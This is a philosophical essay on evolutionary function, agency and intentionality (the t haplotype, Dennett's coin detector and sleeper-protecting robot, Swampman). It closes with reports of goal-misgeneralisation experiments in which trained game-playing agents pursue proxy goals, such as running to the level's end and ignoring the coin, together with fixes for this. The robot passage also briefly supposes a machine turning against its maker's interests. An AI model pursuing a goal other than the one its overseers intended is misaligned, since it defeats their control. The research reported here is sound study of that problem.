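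The best-known example is the *t* haplotype of house mice. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a set of linked genes that covers about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the haplotype, but a poison-and-antidote system impairs the tails of only the sperm that lack it. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports laboratory crosses in which males passed the haplotype to 89.7 per cent of 175 offspring, while females passed it to 51.8 per cent of 203, about the half expected under normal inheritance. Embryos that inherit two copies of the same variant usually die in the womb.

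While the haplotype is rare, few embryos get two copies, and it increases by about 40 per cent a generation. As it becomes common, carriers mate with one another more often and more embryos die. If mating is random, *H* is the share of adults that carry one copy, and *τ* is the proportion of a male carrier's offspring that inherit it, the two effects balance when

*H* = 1 − √((1 − *τ*)/*τ*).

When *τ* is 0.9, two-thirds of adults are carriers. Each carrier has the haplotype on one of its two copies of the chromosome, so the haplotype's frequency is 0.33. At this frequency, about one embryo in five dies, all of which would have survived if the haplotype had disappeared.

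In wild populations the haplotype's frequency is usually only between 0.05 and 0.15. Manser and colleagues sampled 2,177 mouse pups in a barn near Zurich between 2003 and the summer of 2008. The haplotype's frequency there fell from 0.24 to about 0.045, even though male carriers were still passing it to 90 per cent of their offspring and female carriers lived longer than other females.

Manser and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that females mate with several males. If a female mates only with a carrier, disabling his sperm that lack the haplotype raises the haplotype's share of her offspring at conception from 50 to 90 per cent. If she also mates with a normal male who delivers as many sperm, the normal male's sperm get most of the benefit, and the haplotype's share rises only from 25 to 32 per cent.

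This loss of sperm would not be enough to explain the decline, so the carrier's remaining sperm must also compete badly. The researchers' simulations fitted the barn data much better when they assumed that at least 60 per cent of females mated twice and that carriers' sperm were very weak competitors. The evidence for that weakness is thin. In four laboratory litters with two fathers, the carrier fathered 19 per cent of the pups, with a margin of error from 8 to 35 per cent.

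The haplotype is one of many known cases of distorted inheritance. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* reviews the phenomenon in mammals and notes reports of it in a wide range of plants, fungi and other animals. In all these cases, an observer who assumes that every part of an organism works for its reproduction will make mistakes. A male mouse with the haplotype, for example, loses almost half his working sperm and some of his offspring to the poison, without any benefit to himself.

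### Organisms as maximisers

Biologists nevertheless often predict an animal's behaviour by asking what would leave it the most descendants. Grafen has tried to justify this mathematically. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), he set out to prove that results in population genetics correspond to results in optimisation theory. Population genetics describes how inheritance and differences in reproduction change a population, while optimisation theory describes an individual choosing the best available action.

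Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, uses an equation that the geneticist George Price had devised to describe selection. In its simplest form, when offspring resemble their parents,

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is an individual's trait, *w* is its number of offspring and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Suppose half the birds in a population lay five eggs and raise three chicks, while the other half lay eight and raise two. The covariance is −0.75 and the average number of chicks is 2.5, so the average clutch falls by 0.3, from 6.5 eggs to 6.2.

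Once all the birds lay five eggs, the covariance is zero and selection stops. But laying six might be better still, if no bird has yet done so. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, therefore considers the variants that could arise as well as those already present. Roughly, he shows that if every organism is doing the best it can, selection will change nothing and no possible variant will spread, and vice versa. He presents this as support for many biologists' working assumption since the 1970s that organisms act as if they were more or less maximising a quantity called fitness.

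The proof does not show that populations reach this state. Suppose the best-adapted animals have two different versions of a gene. When they mate with each other, half their offspring will get two copies of the same version, so selection can never produce a population in which every animal has both. Grafen's results hold in this case too, so we cannot tell from them alone how close real organisms come to being as well adapted as possible.

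Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, objects that when an organism's success depends on what others do, selection typically does not maximise average fitness, and probably does not maximise anything close to it. In a hypothetical forest of short trees that produce ten seeds each, a tall tree takes more light and produces twelve, so tall trees spread. Once all the trees are tall, none has an advantage, and each produces only eight seeds because it has put so much energy into its trunk. A short tree among them would produce five. A defender of Grafen can say that each tall tree is still doing the best it can among its neighbours, even though selection has left the average tree producing fewer seeds.

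Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one, as people do when they say that nature chose a design. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks the first practice is often justified but the second tends to cause confusion. The two are easy to confuse in the forest example. Growing a tall forest would be a blunder if selection were trying to produce trees with many seeds, but not if we treat each tree as the agent.

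### One purpose or several

Okasha does not think an organism counts as an agent just because each of its traits has an evolutionary explanation. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), he argues that functions belong to traits, while goals belong to the whole organism. To attribute a goal to an organism because of how it evolved, we have to assume that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall end, usually its own survival and reproduction. He calls this unity of purpose. Bennett's unity condition is different because it does not depend on why the traits evolved.

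Okasha compares this to our treatment of people. We can make sense of someone with a few conflicting aims, but if their actions conflict too much, we can no longer say what they want. An ant infected with a liver fluke also behaves in conflicting ways. It looks for food like any other ant, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so the climbing serves the fluke and can't be explained as the ant's pursuit of its own survival.

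The conflict can also come from an animal's own genes. Okasha imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, which would explain the killing, but we could not say that she is trying to leave as many surviving offspring as possible. By contrast, real female rats kill their malformed pups, and biologists sometimes say that the mother does not want to waste resources on young that will die. This as-if goal fits the rest of her behaviour, whatever goes on in her head, because killing those pups leaves her more food and time for others.

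Okasha argues that animals usually have unity of purpose because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes. If each version of a gene has an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg, it will normally spread only by helping the animal reproduce. Treating the animal as an agent then captures a real pattern that we would miss by listing the functions of its traits one by one.

The *t* haplotype escapes this rule, but other genes may limit the damage. Manser and colleagues suggest that genes that make females mate with several males could count as a defence against it. Multiple mating would then serve the female's own reproduction, unlike the poison in her mate's testes, which would not serve his. There may also be a defence after mating. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when both parents were carriers, 78.6 per cent of the surviving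 pups had the haplotype, compared with an expected 90.7 per cent. Something about carrier females therefore seems to reduce the success of sperm with the haplotype.

Wilson thinks unity of purpose is a less useful test than Okasha supposes. If a single conflicting trait destroyed it, hardly any organism would pass. If some conflict is acceptable, it is unclear when we should stop treating the organism as the agent and treat its genes as agents instead. Wilson discusses plants whose mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, make them male-sterile. Plants pass on mitochondria mainly through their seeds, so male sterility can help mitochondrial genes spread even if it prevents the plant from reproducing through pollen. Okasha says that sterility could be a goal of these genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that we could equally say the plant tolerates sterility, or has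 decided to put up with it.

But saying that the plant tolerates sterility adds nothing to our predictions, just as saying that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing. If we know that the sterility is caused by genes passed on through seeds, we can expect that genes elsewhere in the plant could spread by restoring its pollen. Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees. We can still treat the organism as the agent for most purposes and make an exception for the traits where this misleads us.

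### Genes as agents

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described genes as if they were agents that build bodies as survival machines. Dennett later developed this image into a thought experiment about a robot. Dawkins called a gene selfish if its effects tend to increase its numbers at the expense of the alternatives. He did not think that DNA has motives, and he held that biologists could always translate talk of selfish genes back into ordinary statements about which genes become more common.

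Wilson gives an example from fire ants, in which workers with one version of a gene kill queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. We could say that the gene aims to eliminate its competitor, or we could treat the worker as the agent, since she detects the queen and attacks her. Wilson argues that we should attribute goals to genes only when we have to. He also points out that, on Okasha's own account, genes show neither goal-directed behaviour nor flexibility, so the only ground for treating them as agents is that they have effects which evolved because they helped the genes spread. Their unity of purpose is also trivial, since the only purpose anyone attributes to them is to outcompete the alternatives.

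The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this way of thinking "Darwinian paranoia". *Agential thinking* reports Dennett's reply that Godfrey-Smith gave no illuminating examples or extended argument, and that the phrase was brilliant propaganda against a useful habit. Gardner (2019) also defends the habit, arguing that biologists who think this way are more likely to notice patterns and find testable predictions. People who are stumped by a logical problem can often solve it easily when it is restated in terms of agents with goals.

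The *t* haplotype illustrates both sides of this dispute. If we ask how a gene could spread by poisoning sperm, we can predict that it would need an antidote to protect the sperm that carry it, and biologists have found one. But if we treat the haplotype as an agent that wants more copies of itself, we should also expect it to hold back when the male's mate is another carrier, since about 45 per cent of their embryos will inherit two copies and die. The haplotype cannot do this, because the poison acts while the male is making his sperm, before he has met her.

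## A vending machine and a frog: what a selected state is for

The *t* haplotype's poison is for disabling rival sperm, in the sense that this effect helped the haplotype to spread. A signal inside an animal can be for something in the same sense, and then the animal can make mistakes. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it, as if it took the pellet for a fly. But if the signal from its eye means only that something small and dark is moving, the signal is correct. We need to know what the signal is for before we can say that the frog was aiming at food and made a mistake. Dennett approached this problem with a much simpler detector, the coin checker in a vending machine.

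### A coin detector moves to Panama

Dennett imagines a detector built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts it into a physical state, which he calls Q, and the machine then accepts the coin. Some metal slugs put it into the same state, and it occasionally rejects a good quarter. Physics explains its responses to slugs and quarters equally well, so nothing in the mechanism makes one response correct and the other an error. It is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and slugs, only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

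People can easily tell Panama's quarter-balboa from a US quarter by its design, but standard vending machines can't, because American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. Suppose Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chooses the detector because it will accept quarter-balboas. Nothing inside the detector changes, but it now makes an error when it accepts a US quarter rather than when it accepts a quarter-balboa.

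| What the detector accepts | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
| Metal slug | Error | Error |

Dennett thinks that even the first quarter-balboa the detector accepts in Panama counts as correct, although its internal counter may still show 1,435,792 from its years in America. If the detector had reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance would have had no meaning. The detector would merely have suited its new conditions, like Alchian's travellers who happened to take the road with petrol. If somebody then noticed that it worked and kept it for that reason, its function from then on would be to detect quarter-balboas.

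Dennett later explained that he deliberately chose a mechanism so simple that nobody would look for a deeper fact about what its state means. He was challenging philosophers who believe in such facts about people to say how people differ from the machine. He also thought it useful to talk about the detector's errors. If slugs become common, for example, the owners will want a detector that makes fewer mistakes, but if slugs are rare, a better one may not be worth the cost.

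### What a heart is for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic noise. Nobody put them there for a purpose, but animals have hearts today because pumping kept their ancestors alive. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed similar accounts based on natural selection, in which a trait's selected function is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. Pumping is therefore a selected function of the heart, and making a noise is not.

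This account explains how an organ can fail. A malformed heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump, because pumping preserved the hearts it descends from. Robert Cummins, another philosopher, instead defined a part's function by what it contributes to the abilities of the whole system, whatever its history. But as Nanay (2006) points out in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, a malformed heart is still a heart even though it makes no such contribution.

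Nanay also suspects that the appeal to selection is circular. To conclude that my heart is for pumping because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping, we have to assume that my heart and the earlier ones are of the same type. If they are of the same type because they share a function, we have assumed what we wanted to explain. Shape can't define the type, since a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two. Descent can't define it either, since an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, which wasn't a wing. Nanay argues that counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because we can decide what is recent only by asking when the function changed.

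Someone who accepts selected functions can avoid the circularity by first tracing the line of descent and then asking which effects helped the animals at each stage. Forelimbs helped amphibians walk and later helped birds fly. We can investigate when that change happened without first assuming that an eagle's wing has a function, just as we can find out when the coin detector moved to Panama before deciding what it is for now.

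### Specks, flies and food

It is harder to say what the frog's signal is for, because being small, dark and moving, being a fly, and being food usually went together in its ancestors' surroundings. Fodor notes in *Against Darwinism* that philosophers often call this the disjunction problem. The frog made a mistake about the pellet if the signal means "fly", but not if it means "fly or pellet". By making the list longer, we can remove every error the frog could make.

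The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection of a property from selection for it, using his young son's toy as an example. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as a container holding balls of different sizes and colours, with four platforms whose holes get narrower from top to bottom. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls fall to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, there is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because the balls fit through the holes due to their size and would still fall if they were painted red.

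The distinction can hold even when two properties always vary together. A ball 1 centimetre wide has a volume of about 0.52 cubic centimetres, so sorting balls by width also sorts them by volume. But a rod half a centimetre wide and 4 centimetres long has a volume of about 0.79 cubic centimetres, and it could slip through a 1.1-centimetre hole that would stop a ball of the same volume. The toy therefore selects for width, even if nobody ever puts a rod in it, because what it selects for depends on how the holes work.

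Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, applies similar reasoning to the frog. She denies that its signal is for black specks or for shadows crossing the retina, because neither plays a direct part in how a tongue flick leads to another generation of frogs. Pale flies would have nourished the frog's ancestors just as well, had the frogs caught any, and dark pellets would not have nourished them at all. On this account, a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Millikan admits that the signal's content is still vague, because the frog's evolutionary history does not settle whether to describe what helped as a fly, as nutrition or as particular proteins.

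Dennett also describes another possible answer, that the eye correctly signals a dark moving patch and the mistake happens later in the frog's brain. The two answers may be compatible, since a part can have a narrower function than the behaviour it contributes to. The eye might be for picking out small moving things, while the whole sequence from eye to tongue is for getting food.

We cannot find out what a signal is for by counting its usual causes. Dennett takes an example from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who asked why so many animals have visual machinery that responds to vertical symmetry. Before there were buildings, almost the only thing that looked vertically symmetrical was another animal facing the viewer. The response therefore seems to be for noticing that something, perhaps a predator, a rival or a mate, is looking at you.

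Suppose a fish flees whenever this machinery responds. Fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, and the fish loses 200 units on average if it stays put when a predator is present. If one alarm in fifty comes from a predator, then over fifty alarms the fish uses 50 units by always fleeing and loses 200 by never fleeing. The alarm can therefore be for avoiding predators even though something else sets it off 98 per cent of the time. Dennett thinks the only principled way to choose between calling it a predator detector and calling it a detector of predators, rivals or mates is to find out what it normally does for the animal.

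### Dretske's appeal to learning

Dretske wanted a more definite answer. He pointed out that a doorbell's ring normally indicates that somebody is pressing the button, but a ring caused by a short circuit does not. We can call that ring false only because people installed the bell to tell them about visitors. An animal's signals can be false even though nobody gave them a job, so Dretske needed another way for them to acquire one. He thought that as an animal repeatedly meets something and learns to associate it with other events, one of its internal states acquires the job of indicating that thing.

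Fodor objected that this account requires a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned. While the animal is still learning, its responses help to settle what the state means, so none of them can be an error. Once learning ends, the same response to the same thing can be a mistake. Fodor questioned whether anything marks that point. He also objected that inborn states could never have a meaning on this account, and Dretske accepted that consequence.

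Dennett thought that selection, like learning, could give a signal its meaning, and he saw no reason for that meaning to stay fixed. The panda's "thumb" began as a wrist bone, and an inborn signal could likewise come to mean something different to later generations in a new environment.

Learning does not remove the disjunction problem either. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking at a red circle and nothing for pecking at a green square. It may have learned to peck red things or round things, since the grain rewards both equally. We could find out which by showing it a red square and a green circle. If it pecks the red square, we know it responds to red, but we still have to decide whether the response is for finding red things or for finding grain. Fodor also saw this similarity between reinforcement and selection, but he drew a much more sceptical conclusion from it.

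### A robot that protects a sleeper

When Dennett first suggested the coin detector to Fodor as a simple case of misrepresentation, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant. He agreed with the philosopher John Searle that artefacts have only derived intentionality, which is meaning or purpose that something else gave them. An encyclopaedia is about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it to inform other people. If we put it on a computer that answers questions, it is still a tool for our purposes. Searle and Fodor held that human thoughts instead have original intentionality, which comes from nobody else.

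Dennett's reply begins with someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The sleeper can't rely on descendants to look after the capsule. A fixed installation could house it in a place with plenty of water and sunlight, but couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. The sleeper therefore builds a giant robot around the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, and it may have to compete or form alliances with robots that protect other sleepers.

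The robot can work out lesser goals for itself, and some could occupy it for a century. It could act against the sleeper's interests, for instance if another robot persuaded it to give up its mission. Searle and Fodor would still have to say that it only behaves as if it were planning, because all its purposes come from the sleeper. Dennett then compares human beings to this robot, with Dawkins's selfish genes in the sleeper's place. He concludes that if the robot's purposes are derived because of how it came to exist, our purposes are derived too.

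Dennett considers the objection that the robot's builder really wanted something, whereas genes and natural selection want nothing. If their purposes are only metaphorical, it is hard to see how anyone's literal purposes could depend on them. He answers that if every purpose came from an earlier purpose, there would be no first one. The series must start with a process that produces representations without having any, and he thinks natural selection is that process.

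His answer explains how purposes could begin, but it does not show that ours are derived in the sense that an encyclopaedia's are. A shopping list that says "milk" is about milk because its writer was thinking about milk. Selection helped produce people who can think about milk, but it has no thoughts from which theirs could be derived. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees that intentionality must have come from a blind process, but sees no reason to call that process intentional. Human intentionality would then be original in the modest sense that it comes from no earlier intentionality.

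Nanay makes a similar point about the word "derived". His shirt is still white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it, but its colour isn't derived from his care. He adds that the programmer's design is enough to explain what a computer is for, but he doubts that natural selection alone can explain what a mind is for, because of his worry about circular functions.

Nanay also discusses a more basic doubt about whether selection can explain why an animal has its traits at all. Sober argued that selection only removes animals. A cat that inherited sharp teeth from its mother would have them whether or not its blunt-toothed uncle starved. Neander replied that selection can help explain a trait when small changes accumulate. Suppose a trait needs two mutations, each occurring in one in a million births, and the population has a million births per generation. If only one animal carries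 the first mutation and it has a single offspring, the chance that the offspring has both is about one in a million. If the first mutation is useful enough for selection to spread it to every animal, then on average one birth per generation will have both.

Sober can still say that each animal's own traits come from its parents. But Nanay accepts that Dennett only needs to explain why the trait is present in the population, and accumulated selection can help explain that.

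Dennett's robot is therefore more convincing as a reply to Searle and Fodor than as proof that human purposes are borrowed. If a blind process can produce creatures with purposes of their own, having a maker cannot by itself prevent a robot from having them. Searle and Fodor would have to point to some other difference between the robot and a person. Dretske did so when he suggested that the robot might acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have any when first switched on.

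### Natural selection as a designer

Dennett thinks selection gives traits their functions. He also thinks biologists need to take the intentional stance towards selection itself, which he calls "Mother Nature", because it favours one design over another for a reason. In his view, we explain an adaptation in the same way as we explain a person's action, but on a very different time scale.

Natural selection left no written plans, so Dennett holds that no fact decides between two equally well supported accounts of a trait's function. He extends this to what people think and mean. He imagines a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. The gas has always been methane, but when a visitor shows them acetylene, they call that glug too. Dennett thinks there need be no fact about whether they are wrong.

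Von Bülow tests the idea of Mother Nature by asking what she could believe, for example that good eyesight helps a certain animal survive. This belief would be useful in an explanation only if she sometimes favoured a trait because she wrongly thought it was better. Von Bülow argues that this does not happen in the long run, since traits spread because they are in fact better, so we can leave her beliefs out.

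He allows for bad luck while only a few animals have a trait. Bad luck is very common at that stage, because a new mutation starts in a single animal. By a standard approximation, a mutation that increases the number of offspring by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population. Calling the other 98 per cent of cases Mother Nature's mistakes would not help anybody predict which mutations will disappear, so allowing for bad luck does not justify attributing beliefs to her.

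Von Bülow proposes a "selection stance" instead. From this stance, we predict that a process will increase some quality by repeatedly favouring whatever has more of it, without assuming an agent or a well-designed mechanism. The stance applies to evolution, to programs that breed solutions to a problem, and to learning by reward and punishment. We cannot use it to work out which traits will help an animal reproduce. To predict that a bird will protect its chicks by pretending to have a broken wing, we still have to consider what a predator wants and believes. This means taking the intentional stance towards the predator, but we do not need to take it towards natural selection.

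Millikan objects to Mother Nature for a different reason. She thinks functions are facts about history, and that poor evidence about the past does not mean nothing definite happened. Selection does sometimes pull in two directions, as with the peacock's tail, which is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A signal could likewise carry two slightly different kinds of information, each useful for a different purpose. But Millikan thinks these uncertainties are local, because natural selection has nothing like the beliefs or reasoning that might let uncertainty spread from one belief to the next when we interpret a person.

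Millikan also reverses Dennett's order of the stances. Suppose we can see only a small corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks there match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the hidden marks to match the rest of the city only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, Millikan argues, when an animal has acted sensibly a few times, we are entitled to expect more sensible behaviour only because we assume that the animal was designed to behave that way, either by selection or by something that selection designed.

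If she is right, even an as-if goal depends on a claim about the past. But we could also justify the prediction by examining the mechanism. Someone who understood a frog's whole nervous system could predict that it would snap at the next fly without knowing how frogs evolved. Knowledge of selection is valuable mainly because we can seldom predict a complicated animal's behaviour this way.

### Fodor's attack on "selection for"

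Fodor eventually concluded that there is probably no such thing as selection for a trait. If a breeder chooses zinnias that will sell well, and those zinnias also have elaborate roots, she is selecting for their price and not for their roots. We know this because we know what she intends, so we can also predict what she would do if the most popular zinnias had short roots. Natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor dismisses Mother Nature because "fictions can't select things, however hard they try".

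Fodor thought that only general laws could take the place of the breeder's intentions, and he doubted that there are any of the right kind. There is no law that large animals do better than small ones, for instance, because whether size helps depends on the animal's other traits and on where it lives. In his view, an account of why some animals outlasted others, like an account of why Napoleon lost at Waterloo, may be true but does not show what would have happened in other circumstances.

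Sober's toy suggests an answer, because it has no mind and there is no general law that small balls fall to the bottom of things. The toy selects for the width of its balls and not for their volume, even though balls of the same width never differ in volume. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that when two traits are perfectly correlated in a population, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, argues that a later version of Fodor's argument depends on this claim.

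Fodor considered a similar sorting machine and granted that its mechanism determines what would happen to other objects. He objected that natural selection requires competition, whereas the machine would work just as well with only one marble in it. But even if there were only one frog, its gut would turn flies into energy for making eggs, and it would not do this with pellets. Competition then determines how much the extra eggs affect later generations. Stevan Harnad makes the point more simply in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, where he says that when two heritable traits occur together, one may improve reproductive success while the other has no effect on it.

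Fodor is right that we can't tell from a list of survivors what selection favoured them for, and biologists can easily make up a story afterwards. This is a good reason to demand experiments, such as ones that vary the darkness of what a frog eats independently of its food value, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what selection favoured.

### Swampman

If selection determines what an animal's states are for, a creature without a history should have no states that are for anything. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise those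 friends, because he had never met them, and that he had no thoughts at all.

On Millikan's account Swampman's heart has no selected function, although it pumps exactly as Davidson's did. Cummins would say that its function is to pump, because that is what it contributes to the body. Fodor's theory of meaning also gives a different result from Davidson's, because it depends on what would happen in other circumstances and not on the past. Fodor argued that a badly seen cow can make someone think "horse" only because horses can, whereas horses could do so even if cows could not. The same would be true of Swampman, so his thought would mean "horse" too. Dennett doubted that this could show that anybody's thought means "horse" and not "horse or something that looks like one".

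Dennett did not think such an example could refute a theory of the mind. In a passage that Millikan quotes, he compares it to asking physicists whether they would call something a magnet if it attracted iron without the internal alignment that real magnets have. He says the physicists would have much more important things to worry about than what to call it. Millikan agrees that such a creature is absurdly improbable. She adds that if we knew a creature seemed rational by accident, we would be foolish to expect it to keep seeming rational.

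This is sensible advice about a real encounter, but in Davidson's story the duplicate is exact. We could therefore predict what Swampman will do from what Davidson would have done, as reliably as we could predict Davidson's own behaviour. If Davidson usually went to a certain café when he wanted coffee, we can expect Swampman to go there. The as-if goal of getting coffee is equally useful for predicting what either will do. Swampman also has the same internal state that used to steer Davidson to the café. Whether that state stands for coffee, and so counts as a represented goal, depends on whether a state needs a history to stand for anything.

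The case of the coin detector that reached Panama by mistake suggests that Swampman might soon acquire a history. Suppose the café has closed, and he finds another one, likes its coffee and learns to go there instead. On Dretske's account, some of his states could then begin to acquire functions of their own, but someone who was only trying to predict where he would go for coffee wouldn't notice when this happened.

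## Game-playing programs trained by reward

Unlike Swampman, who has a lifetime's skills without the history that would normally produce them, a game-playing program acquires its skills through training. Its neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a picture of the game into a choice of move, starts with random values, so the program plays badly at first. Training can make its play look purposive. Engineers control both the training and the game, so they can test what the play is aimed at more thoroughly than a biologist can with a wasp.

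### How reward changes a network

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, and a training procedure awards it a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. The procedure then adjusts the network so that actions which led to reward become more likely. Suppose a program goes right with probability *p* and otherwise goes left. One simple rule takes whichever action the program has just chosen and moves its probability towards 1 by a fraction *αr* of the remaining distance, where *r* is the reward and *α* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If going right earns *r*₁ and going left earns *r*₂, the average change in *p* is

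*αp*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂).

When *p* is 0.5, the rewards are 1 and 0.2, and *α* is 0.1, one move raises the chance of going right by 0.02 on average.

Price's equation gives nearly the same formula for a population. If a share *p* of its members go right and leave *w*₁ copies each, while the rest leave *w*₂, then *p* changes by *p*(1 − *p*)(*w*₁ − *w*₂)/*w̄* in one generation, where *w̄* is the average number of copies per member. In both cases, how common a behaviour becomes depends on its consequences, and neither the program nor the members of the population need any information about the criterion.

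Training by reward resembles selection in that a program's possible actions correspond to the members of a population. The network is one individual that changes, so training is also a form of adapting, like a plant regrowing a shorter stem. The training procedure calculates how to change each number in the network to make a rewarded action more likely, whereas mutations arise regardless of their effects. Engineers choose what to reward, as a breeder chooses which zinnias to keep.

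After training, engineers usually freeze the network. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, describe the finished program as looking up an action for each situation, without reflection. The frozen program resembles the newly hatched cuckoo, because past success shaped its behaviour but failure will no longer change it.

### The coin at the end of the level

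CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to play it from the picture on the screen. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. Training took 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and in all of them the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

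The researchers then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The trained programs still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a program in new conditions competently pursues an outcome other than the one its training was meant to reward. It differs from a capability failure, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

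A character that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their program on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. They compared it with a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right.

| Program | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Only runs and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin at the right-hand end | 59.13% |
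| Retrained to pursue both of two possible goals | 65.42% |
| Retrained after a person chose between the two goals | 71.70% |

The trained program's advantage over the crude one was real but small, and may only have come from being better at staying alive. Individual levels are more informative. In one, the character jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The two retrained programs used a method that Armstrong and colleagues' company owns and does not fully describe, so outsiders cannot easily check how it works. But a person's single choice between a picture of the coin and a picture of the end of the level supplied information that 200 million steps of training had not.

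During training, the reward could not favour a program that pursued the coin over one that pursued the right-hand end, because both would have behaved alike. What the network learned depended on which was easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal can be easier to learn if it depends on simpler features of the picture or if progress towards it is more frequent. They compare this to human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about leaving descendants.

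The selected function of the character's running was still to get the coin, in the sense that the function of a frog's tongue flick is to get food. Touching the coin produced the reward, and running right became more likely only because it led to the coin. But the as-if goal that best predicts the running is to reach the right-hand end of the level. When the character runs past a coin, the running fails to perform its selected function, as an observer who has watched a few test levels will expect.

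### The wall, the keys and the critic

The program might have been heading for the wall beside the coin, rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

In their programs, an "actor" chose the moves and a connected "critic" estimated how much reward was still to come, so that training could strengthen moves that turned out better than the critic had estimated. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Although the engineers had rewarded the coin, the critic's estimate was highest just before the character reached the permeable wall, and the actor kept going right, through the wall.

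In another game, the program earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner.

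### How much training it takes to separate two goals

Engineers can separate the two goals by including levels in which they lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, but nowhere else, learned to collect them throughout the level.

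Other games need more of these revealing levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a program to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of training levels. The keys and chests game needed about the same share of revealing levels, while a maze in which the cheese usually lay on a dish needed only about 1 per cent.

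Training seldom finds the best possible policy, so including a few levels where the cheese is away from the corner may not be enough to produce a mouse that seeks the cheese. Suppose these make up 1 per cent of levels, and a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0 in them and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. If training stops whenever the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may well stop with this mouse.

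Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used a second procedure that looks for levels with high regret, a large gap between the best possible score and the program's own. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in most levels and 1 in the revealing ones, so the procedure trains it more on the revealing levels. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1 per cent of levels were revealing. The most advanced version, which calculated the best possible scores exactly, still worked in all three games when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But engineers usually have to estimate the best score from the program's past results, and one version that did this performed worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game.

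A program's preferences can be orderly even when training does not settle them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 programs to find an object such as a red cross in a maze, then trained some of them again with a different object. They tested each program on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

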